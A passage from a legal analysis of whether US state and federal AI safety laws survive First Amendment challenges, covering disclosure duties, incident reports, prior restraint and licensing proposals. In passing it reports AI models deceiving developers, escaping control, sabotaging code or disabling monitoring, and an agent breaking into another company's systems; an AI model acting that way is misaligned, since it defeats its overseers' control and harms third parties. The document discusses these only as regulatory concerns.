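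Some critics go further than Salib and deny that outputs are speech at all, including two groups whose arguments Lawfare summarises. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy contend that speech requires a speaker who knows what he is saying as he says it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that frontier models have no intent to communicate. If a court agreed that outputs aren't speech and also gave readers no rights, it might require only a rational justification for a neutrality law. That is a good reason to prefer Salib's view, which denies that developers speak through their models but still protects the people who read the answers.

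Even these critics could draw on *R.A.V.*, where the Supreme Court held that a government may not punish only the opinions it dislikes, even within an unprotected category of speech. It may ban libel, for example, but it may not ban only libel that criticises the government. The case concerned human speakers, so a court would have to extend it to models' outputs. Under the same principle, a weapons law could forbid outputs that give a working method for making a nerve agent, whatever the user's politics, while allowing outputs in favour of the country keeping chemical weapons.

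## Can the state make developers publish safety plans and report incidents?

Three states now require frontier developers to explain how they guard against catastrophes and to report serious incidents. Developers can object to these laws as compelled speech whether or not a chatbot's output counts as speech.

### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, and the other two follow it closely. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA, a public database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

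The key term is "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
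- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it uses outside testers. The statute sets no minimum standard for any of them, but the company must comply with whatever it publishes. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

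A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. For smaller frontier developers, this is little more than a product sheet listing the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put this in the system cards that many of them already publish.

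Other information goes only to the state, and the public cannot obtain it through records requests. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a theft of weights or a loss of control that leads to injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

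SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Only the attorney general can seek penalties. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller developer that ignored its duties would apparently owe nothing under that clause.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats most of this almost word for word, but it shortens the deadline for incident reports. It also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing that identifies the company's owners and contacts. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication duties by regulation.

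Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors check whether a company is following its own published standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so they do not decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Incident reports go to the state's emergency-management agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The start dates in the table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the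 penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
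| Distinctive duty | None | Ownership filing, renewed every two years | Annual independent audit |

John Bailey's American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

Congress may adopt similar duties. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating model development for three years. Dunne (2026) adds in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the draft includes independent third-party assessment, as in Illinois. A federal version would face the same First Amendment objections.

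### From abortion notices to hate-speech reports

Three cases since 2018 show how a disclosure law can fail the Zauderer test, a lenient standard for purely factual and uncontroversial information, or not qualify for it at all.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered two notices that California required of pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion, and give a phone number. The Court ruled against this notice five to four, partly because it described the state's services rather than the clinic's own.

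The ruling on the second notice is a bigger problem for safety laws. Unlicensed centres had to say that they were not licensed medical facilities, which was true, simple and about themselves. The Court still ruled against the requirement, saying it would fail even the Zauderer test, because California had not shown that people were mistaking these centres for clinics and because the notice had to appear in advertisements in as many as thirteen languages. A state therefore needs some evidence of a problem even when it only requires the disclosure of a plain fact. The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual disclosures about commercial products.

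The Ninth Circuit soon considered when a required disclosure is too controversial, in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019). It let the city make phone shops tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. The industry thought the notice was alarmist. The judges found its sentences literally true and did not think that a factual statement becomes controversial just because it is connected to a disputed subject.

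In August and September 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled against two California disclosure laws. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law on websites and apps that children are likely to use. Before launching a new feature, a company had to report on how it might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and make a plan to reduce the risk. The state could demand the report but had to keep it confidential. The court held that the duty probably violated the First Amendment despite this confidentiality, because it made companies give opinions on which content harms children and then act as the state's censors.

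The court said, however, that a duty to measure other risks and report them to the government might be acceptable. It found this duty unacceptable because the "risk" was children seeing speech the state disfavoured.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that made large social-media companies report to the attorney general twice a year. They had to state whether their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, what the definitions were, and how many posts they had acted on in each category. X sued, and FIRE filed a brief supporting it. The trial judge applied the *Zauderer* test and let the law stand, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that the reports were not commercial speech, because a company's views on contested categories of content go well beyond the terms on which it offers its service. It also held that the reporting requirement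 would probably fail strict scrutiny. In 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce these parts of the law. The duty to post terms of service stayed in place.

The phone-shop notice passed, but the reports failed because they made platforms take a position in a public argument. If a state made a platform publish its minimum age for users, anyone could check the answer against the sign-up page, and the platform would not be taking a side by giving it. But people disagree bitterly about whether a given post on immigration is hateful or just political, so a platform takes a position in that dispute whether it defines hate speech or refuses to. The statistics had the same problem, because nobody can count hateful posts without first deciding which posts are hateful. A platform writing such a report for an attorney general who could sue it would also have a reason to move its policies closer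 to his.

A more recent case from the same court is a closer match for SB 53. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's climate-disclosure laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. It let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A company can measure its own emissions fairly directly, but reporting how climate change might hurt its business in twenty years requires much more judgement. Most of SB 53's risk summaries fall somewhere between the two.

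### xAI's lawsuits in California and Colorado

The ruling most likely to affect SB 53 will come in xAI's appeal over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose high-level summaries of their training data, with details such as where the datasets came from and when the developer collected them. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In its motion for an injunction, xAI argued that AB 2013 compels its speech, takes its property without compensation and is too vague.

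xAI wanted strict scrutiny. In refusing the injunction, Judge Jesus Bernal instead treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets intermediate scrutiny, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. On trade secrets, he accepted that a dataset could be one, but found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to separate them from common knowledge in the field.

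On appeal, California's attorney general argues that the summaries help consumers choose between AI products and so are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. Other supporters of the law worry about what a loss would do to different statutes. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that the court's reasoning could undo transparency laws already in force and prevent new ones. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies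 to reveal their training data?*

If the judges apply the Zauderer test to the training-data summaries, California could ask for the same treatment for most of SB 53. If they agree with Bernal that intermediate scrutiny applies, California would need better evidence to defend SB 53 but would still have a good chance. A ruling that the summaries are not commercial speech would be the greatest threat to SB 53, because a safety framework resembles an advertisement even less than a training-data summary does.

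In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over a law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as lending and education. According to the summary of the complaint in JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI argues that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force the company to change its training data and system prompts to suit the state's views. The law also required disclosures, but this objection is mainly about control over the model.

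Two weeks later the federal government joined the suit, the first time it had intervened in a case challenging state AI regulation (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The Justice Department relied on the Equal Protection Clause, not the First Amendment. Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* reports that on the same day Colorado's attorney general agreed to stop enforcing the law and the judge suspended the deadlines in the case. State legislators were already preparing to rewrite the law. The suit therefore stopped before any judge had ruled on its free-speech claims.

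Nobody appears to have brought a First Amendment challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so complying with SB 53 takes them fairly little extra work. A company that dislikes SB 53 could also wait for the ruling on AB 2013 rather than sue.

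### How SB 53's duties would fare

The basic transparency report is the easiest part of SB 53 to defend. Release dates and supported languages are plain facts about the developer's own product, and adding them to a document the company already writes is hardly an undue burden. The reporting requirement should fall under the Zauderer test and pass it. The statement of intended uses is more open to dispute, but the developer chooses those uses itself.

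The framework is a harder case. California would compare it to terms of service, because a company describes its own procedures and doesn't have to define extremism. A developer could reply that the framework isn't commercial speech, because customers rarely read such documents before subscribing. It could also argue that several of the ten topics require it to take a position on which AI capabilities are dangerous. If a court accepted both arguments, it would probably apply strict scrutiny under *X Corp.*

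California's best answer is the qualification in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. SB 53 mostly covers risks that have little to do with anyone reading disfavoured speech, such as stolen weights, autonomous cyberattacks and models that escape control. Help with weapons is the exception. A model can give that help in words, so a company that explains how it prevents it is partly explaining which questions its model won't answer. FIRE's complaint about risk reports that cover a model's expressive output could apply here. But expert-level help with a nerve agent is a much narrower category than "harmful content", and the statute excludes information that is already public. SB 53 also has a severability clause, so a court could strike down this part and keep the rest.

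The framework duty would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. The legislature found that some developers were not reporting consistently or in enough detail, and preventing mass deaths is plainly an important interest. Under strict scrutiny, a developer would suggest less restrictive alternatives, such as having the state test released models and publish the results itself. That argument worked in *NIFLA*, where California could have advertised its own services. It is weaker here because only the developer knows how it guards its weights or decides whether to release a model, so the state could not publish that information on its own.

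Two related duties raise fewer free-speech problems. Requiring a company to comply with its own framework regulates conduct, much as warranty law does. It also gives developers a reason to promise little, but that is a policy weakness, not a constitutional one. The Illinois audit requirement also mostly regulates conduct, since the developer opens its records to an auditor. The published summary of the audit is speech, but it mainly addresses whether the company did what it said it would do, which is largely a factual question.

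The large developers' risk summaries are more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than anything else SB 53 makes public. Some of their content, such as how often a model completed a set of hacking tasks, is as factual as an emissions figure. But a conclusion that the model poses no catastrophic risk is closer to the financial-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in November. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, so xAI's main complaint about AB 2013 would carry less weight against it.

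Incident reports are compelled speech even though the public never sees them, as *NetChoice v. Bonta* shows. But they mostly describe past events. For example, if somebody steals a model's weights and a person dies as a result, the developer must give the date, say why the event qualifies and describe it briefly. Regulators have long required such reports from industry. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's compelled-speech objection to disclosing its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the only audience was the regulator. The legal position is least certain for reports on a deceptive model, because the developer has to judge whether the deception shows a materially higher risk.

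The summaries of risk from internal use look more like the reports in *NetChoice*, because they are confidential predictions of harm. But the harms are quite different. For example, a model that writes a company's own software might sabotage the code or switch off monitoring. A state that asks about such risks isn't trying to keep an idea away from anyone.

The ban on false statements restricts speech instead of compelling it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so falsity alone does not remove the First Amendment's protection. But governments have much more power over misleading commercial speech. If a developer falsely tells customers that it tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, the state can almost certainly penalise it.

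A chief executive's newspaper article arguing that fears of AI are overblown is a more difficult case, because he would be both taking part in a political debate and protecting sales. Nike was in a similar position when it publicly defended conditions in its overseas factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court treated the company's factual claims as commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling on the question. SB 53 reduces the danger to such speech by exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which should protect an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong.

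### Is "catastrophic risk" a fact or an opinion?

SB 53's supporters can say that it concerns facts. The definition includes numbers, and a developer can test whether its model helps people design a pathogen or break into a computer. Even where the answer is uncertain, whether the company carried out an assessment and what it concluded are facts about the company. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. Companies that sell shares have to describe the risks to their business, and these descriptions contain many predictions.

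But the First Amendment also limits securities law. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that made companies say their products had not been found to be "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges objected that this made companies confess moral responsibility for a war.

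A developer could argue that catastrophic risk is a matter of opinion because nothing on the scale SB 53 describes has happened yet. Experts disagree about how likely a model is to escape control, and EFF called the dangers behind SB 1047 speculative. A company whose leaders consider loss of control science fiction must still publish how it manages that risk, which suggests to readers that the risk is worth managing. The Ninth Circuit would not let California require a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate when one international agency considered it probably carcinogenic and most regulators disagreed.

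California told sellers of glyphosate what to say, whereas SB 53 lets AI developers choose their own words. A developer can write that it considers loss of control very unlikely and explain why. State-written warnings continue to attract lawsuits. *'No 1st Amend exception for CA'* (Bilyk, 2026) describes one from October 2026 against a California law requiring warnings on social media. But a law that lets companies choose their own words can still lose in court. X won its case even though it could have defined hate speech however it liked or reported that it had no definition.

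The better view is that the term covers both facts and opinions, and that a court should look at what each duty makes a developer write. A list of the tests a company ran, with the scores, is factual even if people disagree about what the scores mean. An estimate of the chance that a model will kill fifty people is an opinion, even if the company makes it carefully. SB 53 mostly requires descriptions of procedures and results, which favours the state. New York's new office would be fairly safe if its regulations required test records, but a developer would have a much better case against a rule requiring it to estimate the annual probability of catastrophe.

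## Is a duty that must be met before release a prior restraint?

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, but it gives no official the power to stop the release, even if the report is alarming. Several other bills and drafts would give someone that power. The prior-restraint doctrine is relevant to such a law only if a court decides that model weights or outputs are speech.

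Not every duty that must be met before release is a prior restraint. A legislature can require developers to test a model and keep the records, and fine those who don't, without making anyone wait for permission. A law raises a prior-restraint problem when it makes release unlawful until an official approves it, or once an official forbids it.

### Why courts prefer to punish afterwards

In 1925 Minnesota passed a law that let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A prosecutor used it against the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly whose publisher, Jay Near, accused city officials of protecting gangsters and printed a good deal of antisemitic abuse. A judge barred him from publishing such a paper again. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned the order by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that libelled officials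 could sue, but that the government could still block publication in a few exceptional cases, such as when a newspaper planned to print the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

The Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), tested how far such exceptions go. The government argued that publishing the classified history would damage national security, and six of the nine justices ruled against it. Lawyers usually quote the test from Justice Stewart's concurring opinion. He voted against the government because he could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Judges have very rarely found that test met. The best-known exception is a 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

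This hostility has practical reasons. A prosecutor has to pick a case, spend money on it and convince a jury, while a censor can suppress a work by never acting on it. Censors also have an incentive to refuse, because people will blame them for a harmful film they approve but will never see the harmless ones they block. A judge can usually punish a publisher for disobeying an injunction even if a higher court later finds it unconstitutional.

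All this assumes that punishment afterwards would work. It could in *Near*, because the officials could sue. Hughes's troopship exception covers a case where it couldn't, since no prosecution would bring back the drowned soldiers. Supporters of pre-release rules can say the same about an engineered epidemic, but they would struggle to meet Stewart's test. Once an enemy knows when a ship sails, little more has to happen before the ship is sunk. A released model would lead to an epidemic only if a malicious user had a laboratory and succeeded at a lot of work that could fail, so a government could rarely show that the release would surely end in disaster.

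Mark and Scher think a licensing law would not have to meet that test. They distinguish "classic" prior restraints, such as the order the government wanted against the *Times*, from "administrative" ones, which require applicants to seek permission through a set procedure. Courts judge licensing schemes largely by the quality of that procedure.

### When the state may require a licence

Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction anyway in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), because the process itself was unlawful. A rejected exhibitor had to start the lawsuit himself, and in an earlier Maryland case it had taken six months to clear a film on appeal. From *Freedman* and later rulings, Mark and Scher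 derive four safeguards for a licensing law:

- clear standards for approving or refusing;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

These safeguards are necessary but not sufficient. Maryland's censors had to prove in court that a film was obscene, and obscenity has no First Amendment protection. *Freedman* did not let a state suppress protected films, however prompt and careful its procedure. "Dangerous information" is not one of the unprotected categories, so an AI agency that followed every step would still need a legal ground for refusing to allow a release.

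Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to argue that a future harm can be a compelling interest. The Supreme Court there upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful conflict resolution, and did not make the government prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher accept that a court might find loss of control too abstract and would be more receptive to a law about biological weapons. *Holder* helps the government, but it concerned support for named groups that officials had already found dangerous, while most people who use a new model are harmless.

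In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio city's permit rule for newspaper racks because it lacked standards, although nobody had shown that the mayor had misused his power. The rule let him grant or refuse permits and attach any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". A newspaper that needs a permit every year may soften its criticism of the mayor without being asked. If he refuses a permit out of spite, the paper will struggle to prove it, because he can invent a respectable reason afterwards and there is no written standard to check it against.

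In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large park events, the Supreme Court held that *Freedman*'s special procedures do not apply to a content-neutral permit rule. Chicago's officials did not consider what applicants planned to say, so the city did not have to go to court before refusing a permit. The challengers, who were marijuana campaigners, also complained that officials could waive the rules for groups they liked. The Court answered that such favouritism would be unconstitutional, but that judges should deal with it if a pattern appeared.

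*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for sexually oriented businesses, offers a middle position. Three justices in the lead opinion required a deadline for licensing decisions and prompt court review, but did not make the city bear the burden of going to court. They reasoned that Dallas was checking whether applicants and their premises were suitable, not judging particular films or books. An agency that checked an AI developer's security and shutdown controls could argue that it, too, needs only those two safeguards.

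A law that required officials to test a model's answers would be closer to film censorship. Mark and Scher admit that a court might well find such tests content-based, because the examiner reads text. But they argue that blocking instructions for a biological weapon is more like banning conduct, and contrast it with the behavior of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests. The contrast shows why the weapons rule is easier to defend than political censorship, but it doesn't make that rule content-neutral.

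### Five proposals for stopping a model

An early version of SB 1047 would have made developers certify their models' safety to a new state office or add safeguards. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the version the legislature passed would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes, follow a written safety protocol, publish a redacted copy of it and hire an outside auditor each year. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down any copy of a model still under their control. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and altered versions if the alteration cost over $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

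The final version did not require a licence. The attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened, a limit Anthropic had requested. A developer that thought its model was safe could release it and defend that judgment later, as a carmaker does. The threat of liability might still have delayed some releases, but courts do not normally treat liability after the event as a prior restraint. If the model was speech, however, an injunction won by the attorney general before its release would have been a prior restraint.

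On 11 September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Senate negotiators wanted to go further by making developers design products to prevent catastrophic risks and letting the government block models it deemed unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have and disagreed about who would run the safety tests, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

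Who would have to start the lawsuit matters a great deal. If the government could block a release and leave the company to sue, the law would have the defect that made Maryland's unconstitutional in *Freedman*, which it would avoid if officials had to go to court themselves. The senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty to supply evidence is easier to defend than a duty to win an official's approval, but it would amount to the same thing if a company could not release its model until the secretary was satisfied.

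The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said committee work on a bill would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own framework, which includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

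*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the terms of Anthropic's confidential draft, which Politico published on 16 October. Only a federal court could block a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The department would have to prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has an interest in such limits, since a Commerce Department order had cut off two of its models that June.

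A court would find little wrong with this procedure under *Freedman*. Safety advocates object that it makes a dangerous model too hard to stop. They have good grounds, because a model that only its developer can use will seldom pose an "imminent" danger to anyone outside the company, so the government might not have a case until after the release. Critics also complain that the outside evaluators would need no licence, although the evaluators would have to tell the department of an imminent risk within 72 hours. These critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises the bill as requiring risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. By 20 October Anthropic had promised to rewrite its draft's wording on state laws.

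The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, is aimed at models already in use. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the target as a system that can cause "catastrophic harm". One trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026). A company that defied a shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan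 bill* (2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed in the lame-duck session. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. It was prompted by an incident in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The bill would not have covered that incident, because the agent was running in an internal test and used a model that OpenAI had not released.

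A shutdown order can be a prior restraint even though the model is already public. In *Near*, the publisher had put out several issues before the judge stopped him, and the Supreme Court objected to the ban on future ones. If outputs are speech, a shutdown likewise prevents future answers. But the reason for the order matters. In *Arcara*, the state could close a bookstore because of illegal conduct there. An order to stop a model because it is breaking into hospital computers has a similar justification, whereas an order based on what the model tells people about vaccines would resemble the one in *Near*.

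The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would give officials little discretion in individual cases. In November, Reason reported that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress, and Sanders repeated his call for a pause and a ban in early December.

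An outright moratorium seems less like a classic prior restraint than Mark and Scher suggest. They warn that it comes close to one, but courts usually reserve the term for orders and licences, and a statute that forbids something and leaves enforcement to prosecutors punishes people afterwards. The moratorium would be more vulnerable to other objections. If the list of precursor traits covers ordinary current models, as Reason argues, a challenger could call it overbroad, and a developer might not know before training whether its model would have one of those traits. The moratorium would also affect far more lawful activity than a rule limited to proven dangers.

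The table shows how each proposal would stop a model. Where a proposal does not specify who must prove what, the table gives the usual legal default.

| Proposal | Who decides | Standard | Time | Burden of proof | Judge's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed (vetoed) | The developer, then a court | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | No waiting period | Attorney general | Hears a suit once harm is imminent or has happened |
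| Senate draft (stalled in September) | The federal government | Unsafe models; details undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Hears the company's challenge |
| Anthropic's draft (under revision) | A federal judge | Foreseeable, imminent catastrophe | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk | Commerce Department | Must approve any block |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Secretary of homeland security | Catastrophic harm, including loss of control | 15 days for the company to report an incident | By default, the company challenging an order | By default, reviews an order after it is issued |
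| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (not enacted) | Congress | Superintelligence or a listed precursor trait | Banned in advance | By default, the government in any prosecution | By default, at trial |

### Favouritism and delay

Critics of these powers worry about how officials will use them. Writing for the Cato Institute in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and so endangers protected expression. Suppose an agency may block any model that poses an "unreasonable risk". It clears one company's model in three days. Shortly after a rival's chief executive criticises the president, it holds the rival's model for three months. The agency says the second model raised harder questions, which might be true, but the rival has no way to show that it isn't.

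*Lakewood* applies directly to this situation. The danger is real, since a judge found in March 2026 that the Pentagon had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. A company that needs approval for every new model has much more to lose from a quarrel with the government than one that needs it once. The company might also change how its model discusses the administration, even if no one in government asks it to.

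Delaying a model's release can do as much damage as refusing to allow it. Developers replace their models often, so a six-month review could use up most of the period in which a model is worth selling. A large company might survive the wait by selling its older products, but a start-up with only one model might not. A researcher who wants to publish weights alongside a conference paper could miss the conference.

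Some vague standards are less troubling than they look. Brookings points out that "reasonable care", the standard in the final SB 1047, has hundreds of years of legal precedent. But in much of that precedent, courts decided after an accident whether someone had been careless, and gave reasons that later defendants could read. If an official applies the standard in private before a release, nobody else learns what it means. A legislature that wants to use the standard for a licence would therefore have to make the agency publish its decisions, except for details that would help an attacker.

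### Are models like drugs and aircraft?

Supporters of licensing reply that Americans already accept it for dangerous products. Mark and Scher describe how the Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design before approving its production, and how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a drug from laboratory research through trials to monitoring after it goes on sale. In both cases the company has to show that its product is safe, and few people would call it censorship when the FDA rejects a drug.

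Requiring approval before a drug is sold isn't a prior restraint, because a pill isn't speech. The pill's danger is not the reason, since plenty of dangerous books are legal. When the government regulates what people say about drugs, the First Amendment does apply. Congress tried to stop pharmacists from advertising drugs that they mixed for individual patients, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), even though the FDA has power over the drugs themselves.

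The analogy therefore works best for what a model does. An agent that gets into a power company's network and switches off the supply is acting as a machine, whatever text it produces along the way. A regulator could test for that ability much as it tests an aircraft's engines. It could test in the same way whether a developer can shut its model down and whether thieves could copy the weights.

The government can sometimes require a license for software that produces words for its users, too. Mark and Scher cite *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), in which the Second Circuit upheld a registration rule for sellers of a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had told customers to follow the program's signals without second-guessing them. The court thought words used so mechanically were more like commands to a machine than advice. Chatbot users normally read an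 answer, think about it and may ignore it, so *Vartuli* does not cover a model that explains how to grow a pathogen, though it might cover one that sends instructions directly to laboratory equipment.

When the FDA refuses a heart drug, patients lose only that drug, but an agency that blocks a general-purpose model because of its hacking ability also deprives users of its help with essays, translations and legal questions, almost all of which is lawful. A court would ask whether the developer could disable the dangerous ability or limit it to vetted security teams while releasing the rest. Mark and Scher acknowledge that safety training can also have side effects, citing an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations. Requiring a developer to retrain its model to pass a safety test could change the model's answers on other subjects,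 although a court would probably treat that as an incidental effect if the test was neutral.

A legislature also could not simply copy the FDA's procedure. The agency usually aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months, and the drug stays off the market during the review. A film board that took that long and made film-makers prove their films harmless would fail every part of *Freedman*. The analogy can therefore justify licensing where a court agrees that the regulator is testing a machine, but it doesn't show how to license something that is partly speech.

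### Redrafting a 30-day review

Suppose Congress made the government's voluntary 30-day testing scheme compulsory. No developer could release a frontier model until the commerce secretary had reviewed it for 30 days and found no unreasonable risk to national security, and the secretary could extend the review where necessary.

If a court treated the model as speech, this rule would probably fail. The standard "unreasonable risk to national security" gives the secretary nearly as much freedom as Lakewood's mayor had. The secretary can extend the 30-day deadline, so it is not a real limit. The Dallas ordinance in *FW/PBS* had a similar flaw. The police chief had to approve a licence within 30 days, but only after health, fire and building inspections that had no deadline. The AI rule also leaves a rejected developer to file its own lawsuit.

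A version written to meet *Freedman* could work as follows:

1. The rule covers every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the secretary cannot grant waivers.
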